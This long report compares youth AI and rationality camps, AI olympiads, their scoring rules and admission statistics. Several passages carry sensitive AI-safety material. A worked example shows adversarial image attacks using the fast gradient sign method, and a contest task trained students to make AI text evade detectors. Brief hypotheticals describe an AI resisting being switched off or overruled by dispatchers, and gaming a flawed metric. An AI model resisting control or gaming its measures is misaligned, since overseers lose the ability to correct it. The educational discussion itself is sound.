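At the camps, AI shares class time with many other subjects. Davey names some of SPARC's classes from 2016 and 2017. Jacob Steinhardt taught "Machine Learning" and "Tensorflow", a class on software for building neural networks. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman taught "Optimization", and Paul Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". Michael Webb taught a class on long-term thinking about AI and automation.

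SPARC taught just over ten such classes in two summers, or five or six per two-week camp. If it held about four classes a day for ten days, these made up roughly an eighth of the total. The actual share varied by student, because SPARC made half of its classes optional in 2017. The founders thought that conversations after class often helped students more than the classes did, so they scheduled one-on-one time and group discussions. Students may also have learned a good deal about AI risk by talking with Christiano at lunch.

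The example day described by ESPR, a rationality camp, includes a class on Bayesian reasoning, which is a method for deciding how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The method can be used to interpret a medical test. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 9 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do about 89 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone with a positive result has only about a 9 percent chance of being ill. A student could use the same method to judge how much an alarming demonstration by an AI system should change their estimate of the danger.

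In the next class, students consider why talented people rarely set ambitious goals and carry them out, and look for obstacles in their own lives. "Defense against the dark arts" teaches them to notice when someone is persuading them with rhetoric rather than reasons, as when a car salesman claims that a deal expires that day. In the afternoon, they go for a walk to look for things that surprise them, then learn how researchers can mislead with statistics without lying. None of the staff's classes that day is about AI. Before dinner, students run their own sessions on subjects from swing dancing to mathematical logic.

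One example day can't show how much of the whole camp is about AI, and the organizers have changed how they describe that part. ESPR's *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo, apply by June 12th*, an earlier call for applications, listed "AI safety" in the curriculum. For 2026, FABRIC listed "AI evaluation" instead, and its call on the forum LessWrong listed only "AI". AI evaluation usually means testing what AI systems can do and how they behave. Many safety researchers do this work, so the new wording doesn't necessarily mean that ESPR teaches less about safety.

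PAIR covers much more AI. FABRIC's *Ages 16-21 apply to PAIR and ESPR* summed up PAIR's subject as "AI & Reasoning" and ESPR's as "Everything, including AI and Reasoning". According to PAIR's *Curriculum*, students learn about information theory, optimization and transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They compare these with theories of the human mind such as predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and learns from its errors. The camp covers "some of the ethical and safety aspects" of relations between AI and people, which suggests that safety is a minor part.

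On a typical day at PAIR, students have a few classes in the morning and spend the afternoon and evening on projects or on activities led by staff and participants. PAIR mentions a class on loss landscapes, which picture training as movement downhill. Each position on the landscape is one setting of the network's adjustable numbers, and its height is the size of the network's errors at that setting. A student who understands this is better prepared to follow technical alignment research, though the lesson isn't specifically about safety.

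The Atlas Fellowship's 2023 program resembled the camps but covered AI risk only in electives. According to Atlas Fellowship, the core included forming accurate beliefs, markets, mathematical modeling, integrity and "agency" (the habit of acting on one's own goals). Other electives included machine learning, game theory, poverty, climate change and mathematical puzzles. A student could therefore complete the 11-day program without taking a class on AI. The organizers said the content was partly inspired by progress studies, a movement that looks for the causes of scientific and economic progress. Its members are often more hopeful about new technology than people in AI safety are.

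### How the programs compare

The table compares the programs on four points. The shares of time are estimates from the published descriptions. Non-Trivial appears in a single row because most of what its students learn depends on their projects.

| Program | Time on AI | Technical depth in AI | Critical thinking about the ideas | Do students choose their own problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf's AI course | Nearly all | Mostly concepts | Lessons on expert opinion, common objections and the pause debate | In part, through projects and some choice of topic |
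| Non-Trivial | From none to nearly all | Depends on the project | Students research and rank problems themselves | Yes |
| SPARC, 2016–17 | Perhaps an eighth | Machine learning and optimization | Practice in correcting biases | They chose among optional classes |
| ESPR | A small part | Probably low | Classes on persuasion and misleading statistics | They run their own sessions |
| PAIR | Perhaps half | Highest of the group | Students compare theories with experiments | They work on projects |
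| Atlas, 2023 | Electives only | A machine learning elective | Core topic of forming accurate beliefs | They chose their electives |

Programs that spend more time on AI aren't always more technical. Leaf's students probably spend longer on AI than PAIR's, but PAIR expects its students to be able to write a short program such as a binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Applicants can learn this after they apply. Leaf's lesson list has no comparable coding requirement.

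University material goes further into alignment. MIT AI Alignment's eight-week reading group covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. It also has a session on inner alignment, which concerns whether a system has learned the goal its training rewarded. Neither subject appears among Leaf's lesson titles. The reading group has no work between its weekly meetings, so Leaf's students put in more time unless those meetings last more than three hours each. Leaf's students seem to spend their time on a broader introduction that includes policy, careers and present-day ethics.

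Leaf's course includes disagreement, but mostly among people who already take the risk seriously. In the pause debate, for example, both sides can agree that AI is dangerous and differ over whether a pause would help. Holly Elmore, the speaker in that block, campaigns for a pause. No lesson title mentions the argument that extinction from AI is too unlikely to deserve much attention, or the argument that worrying about it draws effort away from the harms AI already causes. The lesson on expert opinion may cover both, and a good seminar leader could raise them even if it doesn't. Still, a student who had read one strong essay by a skeptic would be better able to judge the course.

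Non-Trivial's best-known guests in 2024 were also sympathetic to its general outlook. The EA Forum lists Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work helped inspire effective altruism. Neither would be an obvious choice to argue against the program's priorities. However, Non-Trivial's goals for 2025 included helping participants "engage critically" with the question of how to make a difference.

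The camps rely more on teaching students to think critically than on presenting opposing arguments. Students who have learned to recognize pressure and misleading statistics can apply these lessons to the camp's own ideas. But doubting an admired instructor at a camp full of new friends is much harder than doubting a car salesman. And a student who has never come across the main objections to a forecast may reason carefully from what the instructors provided and still reach a one-sided view.

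Staff have disagreed about how far to promote particular ideas. In 2017, ESPR taught machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing, according to Owen Shen's *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*. Shen had attended the camp's pilot and worked on admissions and as a counselor the following year. He wanted participants to become more involved in effective altruism and rationality, but some colleagues preferred a playful camp where students could explore many ideas without having any pushed on them. Their objections broadened the curriculum. Shen came to agree with many of these objections and grew less certain that the frameworks he had wanted to promote were correct.

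Students repeatedly told Shen that they had no idea how they would explain the camp to their families, and he suspected that the broad range of topics made it harder for them to see what was important. A student who takes Leaf's AI course would have less trouble explaining it, but the course has few other topics for a student who has doubts about the subject.

Shen thought ESPR should have given students more chances to do things themselves. He especially liked the lightning talks, in which every student could speak for about two minutes on any topic, and an exercise that sent students into London to persuade companies to do nice things for them. Non-Trivial's fellowship centers on eight weeks of independent work. Because fellows choose their own problem, however, they can spend the summer on animal welfare and finish with better research skills but little knowledge of alignment. Leaf students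 cover the basic arguments about AI but may not test any of them through research.

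## Course materials: safety and ethics in general AI camps and competitions

General AI camps and olympiads mainly teach students to build and use AI. Some camps also set aside time for ethics, mostly bias, responsible use and the effects of AI on society. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) does not test ethics but offers contestants a separate session on it. Leaf's AI course covers whether people could lose control of AI, a question absent from IOAI's syllabus and the outlines of the four camps compared below.

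General AI programs reach many students who may never hear of one focused on AI risk. IOAI's 2026 final drew more than 500 students from 106 countries, according to Astana.kz's *Astana Hosts IOAI 2026* (2026). That total excludes students who entered a national contest but didn't qualify.

### Four university camps

The table compares four camps whose organizers published a timetable or curriculum outline for 2025 or 2026. Two of them, at the University of Maryland and George Washington University, belong to the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS). Because TRAILS specializes in trust in AI, its camps probably spend more time on ethics than most. The others are Illinois Tech's *AI Explorers*, a one-week online course, and the four-week program at Carnegie Mellon University. Universities run all four, so the comparison leaves out camps run by companies such as Inspirit AI.

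| Camp | Teaching time | Time on ethics or safety | Topics named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 2026 | 55 hours in person, after a week of online Python | Up to 25 hours of morning sessions | Trust in AI, ethical dilemmas, responsible development |
| George Washington, 2026 | 60 hours in person, after a week online | Ethics discussions of unstated length | Ethical use of generative AI, questioning AI outputs, social impacts |
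| Illinois Tech, 2025 | 12 hours online | Part of one three-hour session | Security, safety, ethical use |
| Carnegie Mellon, 2025 | About 160 hours, including breaks | No session named | None, apart from discussions of equity in STEM |

Maryland's students spend each morning on "Trustworthy AI Discussions & Mini-Projects". Over ten days, these sessions take as long as a whole Leaf course, but some of the time goes to field trips and guest speakers. In the afternoons, students do research related to the morning's subjects, so some probably continue with ethics.

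University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Summer Academy Empowers Future AI Innovators* describes the subjects of an earlier two-week edition in more detail. Students explored biases in AI and ways to reduce them. One of the five project groups worked on explainability, which means finding out what most influences a model's decisions. For example, if developers found that a loan-approval model relied on applicants' postcodes, they could see that it might treat some neighborhoods unfairly. Another group taught robots to predict how people move in a crowd. A robot that predicts badly could hit someone, so this project concerned safety in the ordinary engineering sense.

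At George Washington, students build models in Excel and Python for problems in areas such as energy and transportation. They then compare an AI system's recommendations with their own model's results and with human reasoning.

Suppose a town needs buses with at least 600 seats. A large bus has 60 seats and costs $500,000, while a small one has 25 seats and costs $250,000. Excel's Solver, a tool that searches for the cheapest plan meeting the requirements, picks ten large buses for $5 million. A chatbot recommends eight large buses and five small ones, which have 605 seats and cost $5.25 million. A student who checks only the number of seats would miss that this plan costs $250,000 more than Solver's. But the chatbot's plan may account for narrow streets that the student forgot to put in the spreadsheet. The student has to find out why the answers differ before deciding which to trust.

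This exercise teaches students to check whether a system is reliable. The same problem is harder for AI safety researchers when a system works on a task that can't be solved with a spreadsheet and that few people can judge.

Illinois Tech covers "security, safety, and ethical use of AI" in the last of four sessions, along with language processing, large language models and generative AI. If security, safety and ethics take up a third of that session, students spend one hour out of 12 on them. An instructor could use the hour to warn students about putting private data into a chatbot, but would have little time to go through an argument about more capable systems.

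Carnegie Mellon's outline doesn't list the topics of its core classes, so the faculty may teach ethics in them. Students also do a group project that uses AI "for the betterment of humanity". Choosing a good purpose can lead students to consider how a system might fail, but doesn't require it. In an older fellowship described in AI4ALL's *High Schoolers Lead the Way with AI Research*, 14 alumni of the nonprofit's summer programs spent three months on ten projects, one of which ranked ambulance calls by urgency. A mistake in that ranking could kill someone, but a team could build the system, measure its average accuracy and finish without asking which calls it gets wrong.

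None of the four outlines mentions privacy or misinformation by name. The terms "ethical dilemmas" and "safety" are broad enough to include both, as well as loss of control, so instructors may cover more than they advertise.

### Olympiads

Three contests for school students treat ethics and safety quite differently. IOAI (2025) published a detailed syllabus for its 2026 contest. The Polish Artificial Intelligence Olympiad, a national contest that selects Poland's team for IOAI, published its tasks in *1st Polish AI Olympiad*. School Connect Online, a company that runs olympiads for schools, describes its exam for one age group in *SCO International AI Olympiad Class 9 Syllabus*.

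| Contest | What contestants do | Ethics or safety |
|---|---|---|
| IOAI | Train and adapt models | Absent from the syllabus; a side event in 2026 |
| Polish AI Olympiad | Train, adapt and attack models | A few technical safety tasks in the exam |
| School Connect Online | Answer objective questions and analyze cases | Privacy, fairness and ethical cases in the exam |

IOAI's syllabus covers classical machine learning, neural networks, computer vision, and language and audio. It lists dozens of topics but none on ethics or safety, and the organizers treat unlisted topics as excluded. Past tasks also leave out ethics and safety. The six individual tasks from 2025, which IOAI has put online, included counting chickens, matching restroom icons and authenticating antique paintings. One 2024 task, according to the community list *awesome ioai tasks*, was to alter an image generator so that it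 drew a zebra when asked for a giraffe.

IOAI's founders apparently wanted to draw attention to moral and ethical issues, judging by the headline of a 2024 news report cited in *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In 2025, contestants swore an oath that mentioned "collaborating ethically with AI". For the 2026 contest, IOAI's *Schedule* set aside 90 minutes for a UNESCO presentation on AI ethics on a day without exams. The organizers also planned a UNESCO-moderated meeting the next day on Kazakhstan's AI strategy and AI ethics, but it fell during the six-hour second exam, so contestants could attend only the presentation. It had no effect on their medals.

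IOAI also planned an AI Models Track for 2026, publishing the individual tasks for AI models to attempt while the students worked on them (IOAI, 2026). Students who compare the two sets of results may learn more about the pace of AI progress than they would from a lecture, although the track measures only how well the models perform.

National contests often take their subjects from IOAI. The Polish Artificial Intelligence Olympiad announced that the themes of its 2024 tasks would be "analogous" to those of the international contest, but it included more material relevant to safety. One of the seven tasks in its first stage, worth 1 of the 10 available points, was to attack an image classifier. In the final, contestants had to detect images unlike those in the training data. A system that recognizes unfamiliar input can pass it to a person instead of guessing, which can help prevent accidents.

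Safety-related tasks appeared in other contests the following year. *awesome ioai tasks* includes one on detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Its round began on February 17, 2025, the same date that University of Wrocław's *Second Artificial Intelligence Olympiad* gives for the start of the Polish contest. In the national round in Bucharest that May, Romanian students had to tell human writing from AI writing. Students in a regional contest had to do the opposite and produce AI text that detectors would miss. Learning to evade a detector teaches students how it fails, but they can use the same skill to deceive people, and an exam that scores only evasion gives them no reason to think about this.

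School Connect Online tests ethics more directly, with "ethical case analysis" and content on privacy, fairness and responsible innovation. Its *SCO International AI Olympiad Class 12 Syllabus*, for the final school year, includes ethics and sustainability alongside deep learning and robotics. A company can write questions with set answers on these subjects, though a student may do well by recognizing the answer an adult would approve of.

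The names of a contest's partners are weak evidence of what it tests. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host First International AI Olympiad* announced that the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics would help hold a separate Saudi olympiad. The center could have written ethics questions, given a talk or simply lent its support.

### Why a scored exam tends to leave ethics out

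IOAI judges a solution mainly by how well a model performs on data that the contestant hasn't seen. Under the 2025 rules, each submission received a raw score, such as the percentage of images it classified correctly. IOAI (2025) then converted this into points out of 100:

Points = (submission − baseline) / (maximum − baseline) × 100

The baseline is the score of a simple solution that the organizers usually provide. The maximum is the higher of the best contestant's score and 90 percent of the score of the organizers' near-optimal solution. In IOAI's example, where the baseline is 60 percent and the maximum is 90 percent, a submission with 85 percent accuracy earns 83.33 points.

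Many ethical questions don't produce a number to put into this formula. For example, a hospital might have to choose between two models, one of which is more accurate on average but worse for a small group of patients. Two students could choose different models and defend their choices equally well. Judges from different countries would then have to agree on a standard and mark the students' reasoning in many languages. Scoring accuracy is faster and gives teams less to dispute.

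The rules for proposing tasks also make it harder to include ethics. According to IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, non-theoretical tasks for 2027 should come with code that evaluates the solutions, and every task must fit the syllabus. Someone with a good question about ethics would have to turn it into a measurable problem and connect it to a listed topic.

Some ethical problems can meet the first of these conditions. One of IOAI's 2024 sample problems was to remove bias from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists. After training on ordinary text, an embedding may place "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man". One common remedy is to find the direction that separates "man" from "woman" and remove it from words for jobs. If "nurse" lies 0.3 toward "woman" along this direction and "engineer" lies 0.2 toward "man", both move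 to zero.

Organizers could score how much bias remains and whether the embedding still works well for other purposes. They would first have to decide which words should be neutral. Most people would include "nurse" but not "mother", and many other words are less clear. Because the organizers have already made that decision, a contestant can get full marks without thinking about it.

The scoring system is therefore only part of the explanation. For 2027, IOAI has invited more theoretical tasks, including some that students solve with pen and paper, so the organizers are willing to test understanding as well as performance. They could use such a task to ask about specification gaming. IOAI already forbids contestants to do something similar, namely to tamper with the contest system or try to breach the scoring. But the scientific committee would have to add the subject to the syllabus, which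 it updates every year.

### A worked example: altered images

Robustness is a safety problem that an olympiad can score. A system is robust if it keeps working when its input changes, including when someone changes the input on purpose. An attacker can often make an image classifier fail with changes too small for a person to notice.

A simplified classifier shows how this happens. A color photo of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it labels the photo "cat". Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photo of a cat gets a total of 0.5.

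The attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. They lower every number with a positive weight and raise every number with a negative one, so that each change reduces the total. Together, the changes reduce it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. The total falls to −0.46, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat". If the attacker had raised or lowered each number at random, most of the changes would have canceled out and the total would typically have moved by only about 0.02.

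A real neural network has no single weight for each number, but an attacker who has the network can calculate how its error would respond to a small change in each one. The fast gradient sign method uses this calculation:

Altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

The gradient shows how quickly the error rises or falls as each number increases. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign for each number, and changes every number by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the error.

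Another IOAI sample problem for 2024 uses such attacks. Contestants train a standard network to sort small photos into ten classes with more than 80 percent accuracy, then alter the photos to make it fail. In one part they may change the central quarter of each photo by at most 2/255 and the rest by at most 8/255. In *Solving Sample Problems from the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI)*, a blogger reduced the network's accuracy from 82.6 to 61.4 percent.

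The blogger wasn't confident about the size of the changes, and the published code suggests this doubt was justified. The code adds the changes after rescaling the colors, which makes them about a fifth as large as the problem allows, so a full-strength attack would probably have reduced accuracy further. In another part, where the limit applies to the total distance between the original and altered photos, the code exceeds the limit more than tenfold and reduces accuracy to about 7 percent. If organizers who score attacks don't check the limits automatically, the most heavily altered photos will win.

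A defensive task would ask contestants to make the network harder to fool, which they could do by adding altered photos with the correct labels to the training data. The scoring also has to include ordinary photos, because a classifier that always answers "cat" never changes its answer but is useless. Colliding Adversaries, a research competition not aimed at teenagers, asked participants to build a model that resists attacks and still does well on unaltered data.

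The table uses invented accuracies. The raw score is the average of a model's accuracy on ordinary and altered photos, and the points follow IOAI's 2025 formula. The second entry's raw score is the highest and sets the maximum, assuming it exceeds 90 percent of the organizers' own score.

| Model | Ordinary photos | Altered photos | Raw score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0 |
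| First entry | 85% | 45% | 65% | 67 |
| Second entry | 80% | 60% | 70% | 100 |

If the organizers tested only ordinary photos, the baseline would beat both entries and contestants would have no reason to work on robustness. Because the score is an average, a contestant can benefit from giving up 10 percentage points on ordinary photos to gain 40 on altered ones. This trade makes more sense for a system that reads road signs for a car than for a phone app that sorts holiday pictures, which has little need for protection against attackers.

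Contestants might still train their models against one type of attack and leave them open to others. In 2025, IOAI showed contestants provisional scores from one set of data during the contest and held back another set for the final result. The organizers could discourage narrow defenses by using a different attack on the final set, so that such defenses would do well during the contest but badly at the end.

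The same procedure could test specification gaming. Organizers could give contestants a slightly flawed measure to train on and grade them on a hidden measure of the real goal. In the tutoring example from Leaf's subject matter, contestants would train on the share of correct answers and be graded on the skills that simulated students learned. Contestants would need some information about the real goal, or they could only guess what was wrong with the measure. The simulation would have to be small, since IOAI wants tasks that run in under ten minutes on a modest graphics processor.

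### Debates, essays and hackathons

Debate and essay contests can cover questions that can't be graded with an accuracy score, such as whether governments should pause the development of powerful AI. A debate contest could also attract students who would not apply to a mathematics camp. An early example is the EA Debate Championship, which Open Philanthropy named in its call for proposals as a program it had supported. The foundation regarded roles that involve writing and speaking about large-scale risks as a priority.

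In most debate competitions, the organizers assign each team a side. A team arguing for a pause must show that the danger is serious, that companies and governments would comply, and that researchers would use the extra time well. The opposing team can win by refuting any one of these claims. A student who believes AI is dangerous may therefore have to study the best reasons for doubting it, which barely appear in the lesson titles of Leaf's course. But judges decide who argued better on the day, and a fluent speaker can win with a weak case. Students who debate often may also become good at defending any position without deciding what they believe.

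Essay contests give students more time to check facts and revise a conclusion. Organizers can read the whole argument but can't easily tell who wrote it, since a student writing at home in 2026 can get a competent essay on AI policy from a chatbot. At IOAI's 2025 exam, by contrast, contestants could use only one small language model, in short exchanges, while organizers monitored their screens. Essay contest organizers could interview finalists, much as Non-Trivial has its fellows present their research at the end of the program.

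Hackathons, in which teams build something in a few hours or days, are closer to an olympiad. *awesome ioai tasks* mentions a country that selects its IOAI representatives partly through hackathon-style team tasks. IOAI's team contest has also gone beyond standard tests of accuracy. According to IOAI's *2024 Tasks*, teams had four hours to generate an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star's song with existing AI tools.

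A team contest like this could also ask students to find faults in a chatbot, decide which ones matter most and propose fixes. Scoring would be subjective, but it wouldn't affect medals, which IOAI awards only for the individual contest. The four-hour format would suit practical problems, such as finding a question that makes a chatbot reveal private information, better than long-term ones, such as establishing whether future systems will resist human control.

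Contests connected to a longer program can give students more time. Among the programs covered so far, Non-Trivial's 2026 topic awards come closest to a prize for teenagers' research on AI risk and policy. The fellows who compete for them have had eight weeks and a mentor, which students entering an open essay contest may not have. An open contest could reach more people, but entrants would have to rely on what they already know or can find for themselves.

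### "Ethics" and "safety"

The general programs rarely define "safety" or "ethics". In the camp outlines, "ethics" usually concerns how people should use AI and whom it affects. "Safety" appears only at Illinois Tech, between "security" and "ethical use". TRAILS prefers "trustworthy AI", a broad term that can include fairness and reliability. In risk-focused programs, "safety" also includes preventing people from losing control of AI.

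| Topic | Usual label | Examples in general programs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Ethics | Maryland's earlier camp; IOAI's sample problem on word embeddings |
| Privacy | Ethics | School Connect Online's syllabus |
| Misinformation | Either | Romania's task on telling AI writing from human writing |
| Reliability | Either | George Washington's comparisons of AI with other methods; Poland's task on hallucinations |
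| Attacks and misuse | Safety or security | Poland's task on attacking a classifier; perhaps Illinois Tech's discussion of security |
| Loss of control | Safety | None of the examples above |

Many faults in AI systems are both ethics and safety problems. For example, a system like the one in the AI4ALL project, which ranks ambulance calls by urgency, could underrate calls from people with strong accents. An ethics teacher would call this bias, but it is also a safety problem because a caller with a heart attack may wait too long.

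If the engineers train the system to reduce average response time, it could learn to send ambulances to minor injuries nearby before a heart attack an hour away, since several quick trips improve the average more than one slow one. In a safety class, this would be called specification gaming, but it is also unfair to rural callers. In both cases, the engineers should check the results for different groups of callers and let dispatchers overrule the ranking.

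The subjects differ when students ask whether the dispatchers will always be able to overrule the system. They can ignore the list from a simple ranking program, but a much more capable system could have the same reason to resist interference as the tutoring program had to stay switched on. A student could learn a lot about bias and responsible use, or learn to fool an image classifier, without meeting this problem.

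Keeping people in control of the system also doesn't ensure that they use it fairly. The dispatchers could have complete control over the ranking and still put one neighborhood last.

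## Application records: who gets in and how

Leaf and Non-Trivial rejected nearly nine in ten applicants to their main programs in 2026. Both rely heavily on puzzle tests, which they can give to thousands of applicants. The residential camps, which are much smaller, depend more on written work and interviews.

### The steps of an application

SPARC asks for a written application and, if necessary, a short interview. According to Borderless' *Aperçu de SPARC Summer Program*, the camp doesn't require grades, test scores or references. Applicants describe accomplishments, projects or awards they are proud of, so a student whose school offers no advanced classes can still make a good case. But competition results probably help, since SPARC reports that three students at a recent camp had already been to the International Mathematical Olympiad.

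ESPR's 2025 application had three stages, according to Borderless. Applicants filled in a form with a task and some open-ended questions, then did about two hours of further tasks, and those who did well had an online interview. Applicants could use a language model if they said which one and how. Staff would struggle to enforce a ban on language models for work done at home, but they can ask candidates to explain their answers in the interview.

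Leaf uses puzzle tests and questions about impact to select for talent, agency, altruism, and honesty or integrity. The puzzles test one kind of talent. The other traits are harder to judge from a form, because applicants can be coached to sound altruistic and dishonest applicants will claim to be honest. Non-Trivial used a more direct check on honesty in 2026, when it first excluded applicants it had caught being dishonest in their applications.

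Non-Trivial's puzzle quiz takes 20 minutes, according to Scholarships360, a scholarship directory. In 2024 the application had sections on probability, brainteasers and game theory, and Non-Trivial's *Summer program for high schoolers* promised early applicants a better chance of an interview. The staff can now also look at students' work in Research Foundations, the first stage of the program, before choosing fellows. There were 137 fellows in 2026, about one for every three students who completed Research Foundations.

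When McIntyre launched the fellowship, a commenter objected that the quiz's synonym questions were much easier for native English speakers. A Polish student might solve every probability problem but not know that "taciturn" means quiet. The commenter also disliked that the quiz showed applicants their score, because teenagers might speculate about cutoffs and practice for the test, or feel inadequate after what the commenter considered essentially an IQ test.

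### From applicants to certificates

For its winter 2026 cohort, Leaf accepted 11.2 percent of 3,901 applicants, or about 437. The table shows their progress to the end of the course.

| Leaf, winter 2026 | Students | Share of the previous step | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 3,901 | – | 100% |
| Accepted | About 437 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Enrolled | 368 | 84% | 9.4% |
| Earned a certificate | 320 | 87% | 8.2% |

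About 69 of the students Leaf accepted never enrolled, and another 48 enrolled but didn't finish the course. This cohort was the first open to students outside the UK. The share of accepted students who enrolled fell from 92 percent in the previous cohort, which Leaf blames on time zones.

In the summer, Leaf accepted 13.5 percent of 3,580 applicants and awarded 364 certificates. Non-Trivial and Leaf give completion rates of 76 percent for summer and 87 percent for winter, but these appear to have different denominators, so the lower summer rate may not mean that the summer cohort did worse. Leaf calculated the winter rate from enrolled students, while the summer rate appears to be based on accepted students. If Leaf accepted 482 students in summer, they would be 13.5 percent of applicants, and the 364 who earned certificates would be 76 percent of those accepted. The summer rate could be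 based on enrolled students only if almost everyone accepted had enrolled, which is unlikely because only 84 percent did in winter.

The next table puts Leaf's cohorts and Non-Trivial's programs on the same basis.

| Program in 2026 | Accepted | Completed | Completed, as a share of accepted | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, winter | About 437 | 320 | 73% | 87% |
| Leaf, summer | About 482 | 364 | 76% | 76% |
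| Non-Trivial Research Foundations | 532 | 417 | 78% | 78.4% |
| Non-Trivial Fellowship | 137 | 125 | 91% | 91.2% |

If 84 percent of accepted students enrolled in summer, as in winter, about 90 percent of the summer enrollees earned certificates, a slightly higher rate than in winter. Non-Trivial's fellowship has the highest rate, as expected, since its students have already been through an earlier stage.

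The choice of denominator also affects how much Leaf's completion rate appears to have improved. Leaf says that completion rose from 68 percent in summer 2025 to 87 percent the following winter, and that the share of students who handed in one to three of the five activities and then stopped fell from 25 to 8 percent. If the 68 percent is also a share of enrolled students, completion among accepted students rose from about 63 to 73 percent, which is still a clear improvement but only about half as large. Some students who would have dropped out of an earlier course may have declined their places before the winter one began.

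Non-Trivial accepted 13.9 percent of the 3,823 people who applied to Research Foundations, its first stage. The number who went on to become fellows was 3.6 percent of the number who applied, so the fellowship is far more selective than Research Foundations or a Leaf course.

### Who gets in

The students Leaf accepted in winter scored on average at the 91st percentile of adults on its puzzle tests. The median in Non-Trivial's Research Foundations was just below the 99.9th percentile. Both organizations recommend Leaf to bright, open-minded students who enjoy discussion, and Non-Trivial to students with a record of academic or competition success who want to do independent research.

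These percentiles are high partly because the program selects students with high scores. Luck will also have raised some of those scores, so the students' average on a second test would probably be a little lower. The percentiles also compare the students with adults in general, who are easy to outscore for a 17-year-old who practices olympiad problems.

SAT scores offer a separate check on academic ability. In 2024, the 61 Non-Trivial fellows who reported a score averaged 1558 out of 1600, slightly above the 1550 that Non-Trivial gives for Harvard. The 35 finalists who reported a score averaged 1533. Finalists took a less selective program, which had 420 graduates, and those with weak scores had less reason to report them. Many students outside the United States never take the SAT.

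Non-Trivial has also published the gender and ethnicity of its admitted fellows, but only in broad groups. Forty-six percent described themselves as female, non-binary or other, and 54 percent were male or preferred not to say. About 86 percent were Asian or Pacific Islander, white, or preferred not to say. The other 14 percent included Black, Hispanic and American Indian students. Non-Trivial would have to compare these shares with those of its applicants to learn whether its selection process favors some groups. If the applicants had the same mix, the program would need to change its publicity more than its tests to admit a different mix of students.

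Leaf's winter applicants came from more than 90 countries and its accepted students from more than 30. Leaf says most participants in its programs up to early 2024 were 16 or 17 years old.

About half of Leaf's accepted winter students reported no contact in the previous three months with effective altruism, Non-Trivial, 80,000 Hours or Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people interested in rationality. Only 6.4 percent had spent more than ten hours on such sources. Leaf therefore doesn't mainly recruit students who are already deeply involved, which makes it more plausible that it introduces people to the ideas. But the other half had recent contact, and some of those who reported none may have come across these sources earlier.

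### Acceptance rates and publicity

Acceptance rates depend on how many people apply as well as how good they are, but a low rate still impresses parents and universities. Leaf's 2021 pilot accepted about 23 percent of its applicants. Two years later, its Changemakers Fellowship drew 755 applicants. If the pilot had attracted that many people and chosen the same 16 students, its acceptance rate would have been about 2 percent.

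More publicity can also bring better applicants. Leaf's director thought the quality of applications improved as the number rose to 755, up from 174 for the residential program a year earlier. But the acceptance rate alone can't show whether a program attracted more strong candidates or a viral video brought in many people with no real chance.

According to *Leaf Summer 2026*, all applicants get free access to Leaf's self-study courses, which gives people another reason to apply. Students who only want the course materials still count as applicants, and usually as rejected ones, which makes Leaf's selective program look harder to enter.

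Application numbers can be a poor guide to students' ability, as Non-Trivial's history shows. It received more than 35,000 applications in its first two years or so, compared with 3,823 for its Research Foundations program in 2026, yet the 2026 students had the highest median puzzle score of any cohort.

Publicity also affects which students apply. A flyer from Leaf (2026) that a British school shared quotes four students and identifies them by achievements such as qualifying for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination or winning a national science medal. Students with similar records may decide that Leaf is for people like them, while curious students who have never entered a contest may rule themselves out before Leaf can test them.

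### Whether selection scores predict anything

A program's application scores should identify the students who will benefit most or contribute most later. The closest evidence on whether they do comes from two introductory effective altruism courses for university students.

Yale's effective altruism group interviewed applicants to its course, scored them from 1 to 5 on several traits and admitted about 15 per round. After noticing that some people it had barely accepted became extremely involved in the group, it ranked admitted students by their later involvement, from dropping out of the course to serving as the group's president. In four rounds during 2019 and 2020, the correlation between interview scores and later involvement ranged from −0.23 to 0.10, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none.

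The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics (LSE) had better results. It tested applicants in online groups of four to six, which discussed an article, estimated the number of piano tuners in London, and debated whether it would be better to save a child from malaria or remove 100 tonnes of carbon from the atmosphere. Total application scores accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in students' overall performance, which covered discussion and involvement. When the LSE group weighted each part of the score separately to fit the results, the share rose to 69 percent. But weights fitted afterwards to a small number of students usually predict less well for other people, so the LSE group would need to test them on new applicants.

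The group interview and prior knowledge of effective altruism accounted for nearly all of this predictive power. The scores that readers gave written applications for altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment didn't predict overall performance. Applicants showed open-mindedness by describing a time they changed their minds, and a commenter suggested that such a score might instead measure a tendency to give in to social pressure. Leaf also looks for altruism in written answers, so this result is some reason to doubt that part of its selection process.

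LSE's total scores predicted how well students took part in discussions, probably because the interview was itself a discussion. LSE's facilitators judged both, so a facilitator who liked an applicant in the interview may also have rated their participation generously later. The scores didn't predict involvement with the group, the outcome Yale had studied.

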